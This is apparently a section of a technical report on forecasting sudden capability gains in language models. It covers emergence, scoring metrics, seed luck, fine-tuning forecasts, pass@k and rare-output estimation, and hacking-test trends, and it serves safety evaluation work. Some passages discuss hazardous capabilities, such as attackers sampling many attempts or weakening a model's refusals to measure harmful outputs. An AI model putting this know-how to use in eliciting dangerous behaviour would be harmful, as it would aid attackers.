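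## Experiments on sudden capability gains

If small models show no progress on a test, the test may hide a real jump in ability, or its scoring may be too coarse. Finer scoring can turn flat results into a usable trend, but only if the underlying ability is improving gradually.

### The argument over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on a simple arithmetic test stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, then rose sharply.

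Another of their examples shows how a flat score can mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute, without the architecture change they had proposed.

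Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden capability gains come mostly from how answers are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. This is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those metrics anyway. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden rise became smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original scoring.

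Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that this could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable abilities. That was too strong, since a year later he and other colleagues were studying why test scores were still so hard to predict.

The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks, and found that it improved even while scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

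### Twenty steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model has to get every one right. If its accuracy is 80% on each step, it completes the task 0.8^20 of the time, or about 1%. If its accuracy is 95%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. If a person can repair one failed step, these success rates rise to about 7% and 74%.

| Accuracy on each step | Model completes all 20 steps alone | Task succeeds with one repair allowed |
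|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 85% | 3.9% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 73.6% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 98.3% |

On a test of 50 tasks that each require 20 correct steps, a model with 80% accuracy per step has a 56% chance of solving none of them. A filter that removes unsolved items could therefore drop the whole test, even though scoring each step separately would show that the model does fairly well. Scoring steps separately is the best practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues, and it makes forecasting easier.

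Scoring each step separately doesn't reduce the rise in risk. If an attack does harm only when all 20 steps work, then going from 80% to 95% accuracy per step makes it about 31 times more likely to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same reply to the mirage argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, where they note that in many settings that matter for policy, the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous. Human help makes the rise less steep, but the danger begins at a lower accuracy. If a person can repair one failed step, a model with 85% accuracy per step is more likely to succeed than a model with 90% accuracy working alone.

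A forecaster can predict the score for a whole task by multiplying the forecasts for its steps, but this fails if even one step has no forecast, as with the five-step attack described earlier. The method also assumes that accuracy on a single step improves smoothly, and several experiments suggest that this isn't always true.

### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. They ran 12 tests on versions saved throughout training. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, MMLU and the Chinese exam test C-Eval), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

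They also trained 28 models with at most 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and all scored close to chance on the same four tests. A developer using those 28 models to forecast the performance of larger ones would have seen no trend and might well have dropped a third of the tests, including both mathematics tests.

Finer scoring did not remove the threshold on MMLU or C-Eval. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer started to rise at about the same loss as their test scores did. The Brier score did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, so lower is better, and Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps disappear in another family of models. However, Du and colleagues point out that a model scores 0.75 by giving each of four options 25%, and their models did no better than that until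 they reached the threshold.

A Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a model puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the other three. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, the score improves to 0.75, although the model still knows nothing more about the answers. A forecaster who replaces a flat score with a smooth measure therefore has to check that the measure tracks the ability in question.

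In these experiments, the curve bends at the threshold rather than leaping vertically. A forecaster who had results from several models past the bend could have extended the trend, but would have been badly wrong without any. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on GSM8K, where other researchers have found that the loss on correct answers improves while scores are still near zero. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

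### Luck in training

Developers normally train one model at each size. The result might differ if they trained it again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting values and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to measure how much results vary between seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As size increased, the share of models in the high-scoring group rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

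An invented example shows how a smooth average can hide jumps in single runs. Suppose a successful model scores 90% on a task, a failed one scores 2%, and only the share of successes changes with size:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score over many runs | One developer's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 2% |
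| 4 | 75% | 68% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no single model scores near 46% or 68%. A developer who trains one model at each of the first three sizes has a 38% chance of getting three failures. That developer would probably drop the task, even though the next model would have a 75% chance of being able to do it. Another developer might succeed at size 2, fail at size 3, and conclude that the ability gets worse with scale. Some of the irregular curves in surveys of scaling could be due to this kind of luck.

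In a case like this, a forecast should give the chance of success as well as a score. A safety team can use a forecast of "a 75% chance of scoring about 90%", but the average, 68%, is a score that no trained model would get. The chance of success also matters across the industry. A single run at the smallest size has only a 5% chance of success, but if ten developers each train such a model, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets the ability.

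Zhao and colleagues also tried this on real language models. Because training a large model dozens of times would cost too much, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised part of the last layers, and trained them further on mixes of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mix. When MMLU made up 10% of the training data, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at least 25%. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the ordinary training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

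This experiment is weaker evidence than the one on addition. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, but the failed models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. So the split mostly separates models that had learned the answer format from models that hadn't. The experiment shows that a jump can remain under a continuous measure, but not that models learn a subject all at once.

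### What changes inside the model

If a jump is real, something in the model should change at the same time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that change in Pythia, a family of open models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size.

One task was to continue a repeated list. Given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should produce 9. Some smaller models never learned this. All 20 models at the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version of a model and the next.

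Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens, and many units called heads share this work. Baherwani and colleagues took the version of the model saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the version saved just after. This produced most of the gain, so the rest of what the model needed was largely in place before the jump.

The jump may be a little less sudden than it looks. On a graph of probabilities, a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is invisible, but it halves the loss on that token, from 13.8 to 6.9. A graph of the loss might have given some warning. This objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' results, because they found separate groups in the loss itself.

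Some tasks are also impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. This shows that not all jumps come from how answers are scored. This limit on layers may matter less for models that write out their reasoning, since they can spread a long calculation over many tokens.

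Evidence of this kind is still rare. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that researchers have begun to find internal mechanisms for only a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested in this way.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning small models

A sudden gain can still be predictable. Snell and colleagues looked for advance signs of it by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning when they were weaker, than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples brought the ability out in even weaker models.

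They described the shift with the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which scores leave chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the small models. To forecast when a model will manage without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt. With invented values of k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.8, scores would leave chance at a loss of 2.5 after 1,000 examples, 2.3 after 100, and 2.0 with only five examples in the prompt.

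Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests they tried, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They then removed the strongest small models from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Test | How far ahead, in training compute |
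|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is progress on items that other methods drop. But a factor of four gives much less warning than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. In a trial on APPS, a hard coding test on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2%, they forecast that scores would start to rise at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach that loss, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

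The researchers also chose four tests on which they already knew larger models would succeed. As with the hint method, the results therefore don't show how often this method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

For hazardous capabilities, the method has a further drawback, because the developer must teach small models the dangerous skill. Snell and colleagues found that sets of a few hundred examples were often the most informative. They also suspect that fine-tuning will work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills. Even so, the results are useful as a warning about models whose weights are public. Anyone with the right examples can fine-tune such a model, so if fine-tuning brings out an ability in weaker models, a forecast based on prompting alone may come too late.

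### An early warning during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an individual training run would gain an ability, and included tests for false alarms. The ability was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "blue" followed "red" the first time, the model should predict "blue" after the next "red". An attention head that attends to the previous token usually forms before induction does, so Howe used its appearance as the warning signal.

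The main experiment used 30 two-layer models, identical except for the seed, trained on an artificial language. They gained the ability between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The models showed warning signals in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, when the change was practically under way.

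Howe then fixed the rule and registered it before training new models. Howe forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the signal, which was correct for 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The predictions were registered in Howe's own public code repository rather than with a third party, so the result is stronger evidence than a retrospective fit but weaker than an independently registered forecast.

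To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that were blocked from gaining the ability, either by data with no repeated sequences or by having only one layer. The signal never appeared in these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. These false alarms disappeared when Howe required an early improvement in the model's copying as well as the internal signal. The corrected method gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

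The fixed window failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between signal and ability 2.27 times longer. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability typically appearing at about 1.19 times the step number of the signal. A range around that figure held for all five runs in another registered test.

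The design is careful, and other early-warning research would benefit from copying its false-alarm tests. But the ability is very simple, and researchers already knew what comes before it. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of a comparable signal. The method also gives its warning only once training has begun, like the neural network of Hu and colleagues.

### From small models to frontier training

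Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are thousands of times larger than most of the models in these experiments. The small models are enough to refute the claim that better scoring always removes a jump, since that takes only one counterexample. The experiments can't show how common real jumps are in frontier models, though, because the researchers mostly chose tasks where they expected jumps.

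It is also unclear how much the random seed matters in a frontier run. Larger models generally learned the same skill more reliably. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, for example, the split at 0.5 billion parameters had disappeared at 1.5 billion. Frontier models may be large enough to avoid this problem, or it may recur with harder skills, so that every generation of models has some abilities that depend on the seed. Finding out would require training a frontier model many times, which no developer is likely to pay for.

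Most of these experiments leave out the training that frontier developers do after pretraining, which often rewards models for solving problems. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that this training could make abilities appear earlier than a forecast for the pretrained model implies, though fine-tuning on one task only roughly approximates it.

Developers could cheaply check whether luck is distorting the results from their own small-model ladder. If the ladder has four sizes, each costing ten times as much to train as the one before, training the two smallest models ten times each instead of once would add about 9% to its cost. If models trained from some seeds solve an item and those from other seeds fail it completely, the developer should forecast a chance of success instead of dropping the item as noise. If the models from every seed fail, results may still differ between seeds at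 a larger size, as they did on the addition task once models were deep or wide enough to learn it.

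## Measuring success rates close to zero

Small models that fail an item from every seed may still have a slight chance of solving it, which more attempts would reveal. If a model's true pass rate is p and its attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

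For 100 attempts, the limit is 2.95%. When p is small, the limit for n attempts is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same formula to find the smallest probability that a fixed number of attempts will probably detect.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the pass rate | Cost as a share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.002% |
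| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 20% |

The last column extends ByteDance's estimate for its 12-billion-parameter model on a test that uses a million tokens per run. A filter based on 100 attempts, like the one in ByteDance's clustering method, can easily drop an item that the model would solve once in a few hundred tries. A developer can run many more attempts when answers are short, but this is harder for long tasks. On a test of 40 hacking tasks that each take a million tokens per attempt, 10,000 attempts per task would take about 8% as much compute as training the model.

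The limit also applies only to an item chosen before anyone has seen the results. Suppose a test has 164 items, as HumanEval does, and a model's true pass rate is 4% on each of them. After 100 attempts at each item, about three items will have no successes, and the 2.95% limit will be wrong for all three. A limit that holds for all 164 items at once, with 95% confidence, is 7.8%.

### Zeros on tasks with several steps

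Evaluators can learn much more from failed attempts if they split a long task into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. The evaluators started the model ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, and all 40 attempts failed.

Forty failed attempts at a whole task put an upper limit of 8.8% on its success rate, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures spread over four steps give a limit of about 0.006%, because the model has to succeed at every step. This assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the test measured. If a single hidden factor, such as the model's initial plan, determines success at all four steps, the 0.006% limit doesn't hold.

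The limit for many attempts depends on whether the model loses its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single steps. If the model keeps the steps it has completed, they can guarantee this for only 10 attempts. They also cite evidence that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

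### Sampling until the model succeeds

A forecaster who knows only an upper limit on a small model's pass rate has no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* introduces PassUntil, a method that tries to measure the rate itself. The model keeps attempting an item until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tests.

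Sampling until r successes and dividing r by the number of attempts, K, overestimates the pass rate on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% with r = 1 and 0.2% with r = 2. With r = 1, the relative error is larger for weaker models, so growth in the pass rate looks slower than it is. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias but requires at least two successes. The pass rates the researchers report for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they used a fixed number of attempts for those problems and avoided this bias.

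Those two problems show the reason for fitting a separate curve to each item. As models grew from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate on the easier problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On the harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. Averaging the two problems would almost completely hide the gains on the harder one.

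Some problems had too few successes even for this, so the researchers forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier problems. The forecasts for the hardest problems therefore depend on this relation also holding for them.

The largest model that they forecast had 2.4 billion parameters:

| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | One curve for the whole test | One curve per item |
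|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

With one curve per item, the best forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value and the worst by 19%. It's impressive that pass rates this low follow a usable trend. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the largest model used to fit the curves, and it failed more than 94% of attempts on every test. So these results can't show how well the method forecasts a rise to 50% or 90%.

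PassUntil does not work on questions that can be answered by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides small gains. About 300 attempts will probably reveal that a pass rate has risen from zero to 1%, but an evaluator would need roughly 15,000 attempts with each model to show a rise from 25% to 26%. The researchers also removed 9 of 50 items from Emoji Movie, a test of naming films from emojis, because the titles were common words that a model could produce by chance. So even this method drops some items, though it does so because of their content.

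More attempts did not make every task predictable. The researchers tried eight artificial pattern-copying tasks, and on three the smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 attempts per question. On the other five, the pass rate grew faster than the fitted law predicted, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. They proved that tasks with several steps should show the opposite pattern if each step follows the law. Perhaps a second mechanism takes over as models get larger, but the researchers describe their check of that idea as superficial.

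### Why a low pass rate can still be dangerous

Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole test, it is the average of this probability over the items. A pass rate too low to show up in 100 attempts can still give a high pass@k:

| True pass rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Pass@1,000 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
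| 0.1% | 90% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This matters for hazardous capabilities when each attempt takes little time or money and the attacker can check whether it worked. Software often meets both conditions, since a program can run thousands of candidates and keep any that pass a test. A pass@1,000 close to 100% is of little use to an attacker who can't tell the one correct answer from 999 wrong ones. It also matters less if failed attempts take a lot of time or money, or alert the defender.

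An evaluator who has recorded n attempts at an item can estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k of those attempts that contain at least one success. For example, one success in 100 attempts gives a pass@10 of 10%. This works only when k is no larger than n, so 100 attempts are too few to estimate pass@1,000 this way.

### Forecasting pass@k from fewer attempts

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per item. They could check the forecasts because earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from Code Contests (competitive programming), MATH and AdvBench (harmful requests).

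A common approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, but this has sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the pass rates in a test follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most likely, then calculate pass@k for that distribution.

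They also allocate attempts adaptively. Each attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because at large k nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hard items. Items with pass rates of 25% and 75% will both be solved many times in 1,000 attempts.

Their method gave the most accurate forecasts across the three datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the alternatives. They say it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from adaptive sampling. In a simulation with 64 items and 256 total attempts, the typical error in pass@1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with even sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling. An older way of fitting a beta distribution was off by 17 points with even sampling and 5 with adaptive sampling. However, this test favoured the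 new method because the simulated pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution.

Adaptive sampling helps most when a test has many easy items and a few very hard ones. When most items are hard, as in a set of dropped items, it saves few attempts on easy ones and ends up close to even sampling.

The beta distribution also assumes that no item has a pass rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues tried a version that adds a separate group of unsolvable items. But with 10,000 attempts per item, they could not measure pass rates below about 0.01%, so they could not tell unsolvable items from very hard ones.

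### What a fixed number of attempts cannot determine

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that forecasters generally cannot avoid such assumptions by testing many more items.

Take two invented tests with very many items. On test A, a model never solves a quarter of the items, always solves another quarter, and solves the remaining half with a probability of 50%. On test B, it solves half the items 14.6% of the time and the other half 85.4% of the time. An evaluator who makes three attempts at each item will get the same results on both:

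| Successes in three attempts | Share of items, test A | Share of items, test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| 1 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 2 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 31.25% | 31.25% |

But with 1,000 attempts per item, the model will solve 75% of test A and nearly all of test B. A million more items would only make the same four percentages more precise, while a fourth attempt at each item would distinguish the two tests.

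If an item's success rate is p, the chance of any particular number of successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n. The results therefore determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the items. The chance of failing k times, (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k, so its average also depends on later moments when k is larger than n. In general, a range of pass@k values then fits the data equally well.

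Some sets of moments are exceptions because only one distribution is compatible with them, and that distribution determines pass@k for every k. For example, if a model fails every attempt at every item in an endless supply of items, all the pass rates must be zero. The theorem also concerns a test as a sample of items, with only the number of successes on each item recorded. It doesn't rule out learning a single item's pass rate, since more attempts at that item will always narrow it down.

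To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh took four sets of results with 10,000 recorded attempts per item. They calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with 16 or 64 attempts per item, if the evaluator had unlimited similar items:

| Test and model | Recorded failure rate at k = 1,000 | Compatible with n = 16 | Compatible with n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
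| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Code Contests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest compatible failure rate is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. The largest factor is less dramatic than it sounds because the lowest rate in that range is very close to zero. Code Contests has the smallest factor but the widest range in percentage points. That range is the most troubling of the four for someone worried about a hazardous capability, because the model might solve anywhere from 22% to 50% of the problems.

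The ranges for 64 attempts are encouraging, but a real test has a limited number of items. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that accounts for this limit, though it uses only the share of unsolved items. For Llama 3 8B on MATH with 16 attempts, the interval typically runs from almost zero to 42%. There is also no easy rule for when 64 attempts will be enough. In artificial tests with the same nine hard items, changing only the 119 easy ones altered the relative width of the range at n = 16 by a factor of 28.

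Fitting a distribution narrows the range by adding an assumption, which can be wrong. On GSM8K, one item had a pass rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per item smoothed over the hard item and predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 85 times too low. On the other three datasets, the predicted failure rate was somewhat too high. Adaptive sampling can put more attempts where they are most useful, but it still needs such an assumption.

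Even 10,000 attempts per problem can leave the pass rate on a single item uncertain. In the Code Contests results, the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Any one of them, taken alone, could have a pass rate of 0.03%, which would give it a 26% chance of being solved in 1,000 attempts. They can't all have pass rates that high, because the model would then almost certainly have solved several of them. The data limit the average pass rate across these problems much more tightly than the highest pass rate among them.

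### Forecasting rare behaviour across many prompts

Evaluators can also miss hazards because they try too few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*) tested whether a few hundred prompts that mostly fail to produce harmful output can predict the worst result among many thousands. They measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, ranked the prompts, and fitted a line to the ten highest scores.

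The score is −log(−log p), so the line means −log p shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. OpenAI's coding law has the same shape, with compute in place of prompts. Suppose −log p is 16 for the top prompt in 100 and 8 for the top prompt in 1,000. It should then be 4 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 2 for the top prompt in 100,000. Over these four steps, p rises from about one in nine million to 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%.

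For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used four Claude models. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The table converts their average errors into factors and compares the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts:

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal curve |
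|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The forecast for the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the large average error must come from a minority of very bad misses. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, and underestimates are the worse error for a safety team. But most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source.

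Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They show that the forecast can fail badly when later use includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks, which is the positivity problem again, with prompts in place of items. If one prompt in a hundred million is of that kind, a million test prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real ones will contain about a hundred. Trends among the ordinary prompts need not predict how a model will respond to those hundred.

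Better sampling methods can reduce the computation needed to measure rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled from a deliberately less safe version of a model, reweighted the results, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that existing methods either often return zero or tend to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but they tested it only on models with one to four layers.

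Methods like these are easier to apply to a behaviour a model suppresses than to an ability it lacks. A developer can make harmful answers more common by weakening the model's refusals, but needs hints, fine-tuning or a stronger model to make rare correct solutions more common.

### Which dropped items sampling can bring back

Sampling can bring an item back into a forecast if small models solve it at least once in every few thousand attempts, each attempt takes little compute, and a computer can check the answer. Many hard coding problems probably meet these conditions. For the 15 problems that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast, 10,000 attempts at 500 tokens each would take only 75 million tokens per model. The forecaster also needs successes at several model sizes, because one success by the largest of the small models gives a starting point but doesn't show how fast the success rate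 rises with size.

More attempts help much less with multiple-choice questions, where correct guesses hide a very low rate of real success, and with long tasks, where each attempt is expensive. They don't help at all if nobody can check the answers reliably. These are serious limitations for measuring hazardous capabilities, since realistic tests often involve long tasks, and checking a biological protocol may require laboratory work.

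It is not practical to run enough attempts to distinguish a broken item from one that a small model solves once in a billion tries, because detecting such a rare success would take about three billion attempts. A forecaster can say that the small model's pass rate is below some limit, but that limit does not apply to the target model.

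## Whether hazardous capabilities fall among the dropped items

No published study seems to have compared how predictably hazardous and harmless test items scale. The next best evidence is how successive frontier models have scored on tests of hazardous capabilities. If earlier models scored close to zero on a test and later ones did well, a forecaster using a small-model ladder would probably have dropped most of the test's items before scores rose.

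That pattern appears on several of the most worrying tests, especially in hacking. It also appears on hard tests of harmless skills, but not on some tests of biological knowledge. Whether a filter drops an item seems to depend on how hard the item is, and danger matters mainly because the most dangerous tasks are so hard.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how many new tasks later generations of models could solve in several subjects, including hacking. The hacking tasks were 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two separate attempts, which rules out most lucky successes. They then estimated how strongly a model's generation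 affected its chance of unlocking a task:

| Test | Subject | Effect of model generation (regression coefficient) | Clearly larger on harder tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 0.63 | Yes |
| Capture-the-flag | Hacking | 0.49 | Yes |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.25 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0.19 | No |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.10 | No |
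| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.04 | No |

Hacking ranks near the top, but mathematics ranks higher, so newly solvable tasks are not limited to dangerous subjects. The estimates are rough, because FrontierMath had only 12 tasks and the hacking results came from a different set of models. The values in the last column are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers rated a task's difficulty by how often these same models solved it, and tasks that every model could already solve left no room for improvement.

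The study compares generations of models, not amounts of training compute, so it can't show whether hacking is harder to forecast than mathematics.

### Hacking tests that started at zero

Much of the public evidence on AI models' hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models solved apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time in 2025.

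Expert-level cyber tasks usually require more than ten years of experience. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete them before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Other models' results make this look less like a single leap. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives expert-level scores of 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. A developer forecasting in early 2025 would have had only scores of zero, but by early 2026 there was a trend to extend. Small differences between these scores mean little. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 70-task version of the test with only eight expert tasks,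 so mastering one more would add 12.5 percentage points to the expert-level score.

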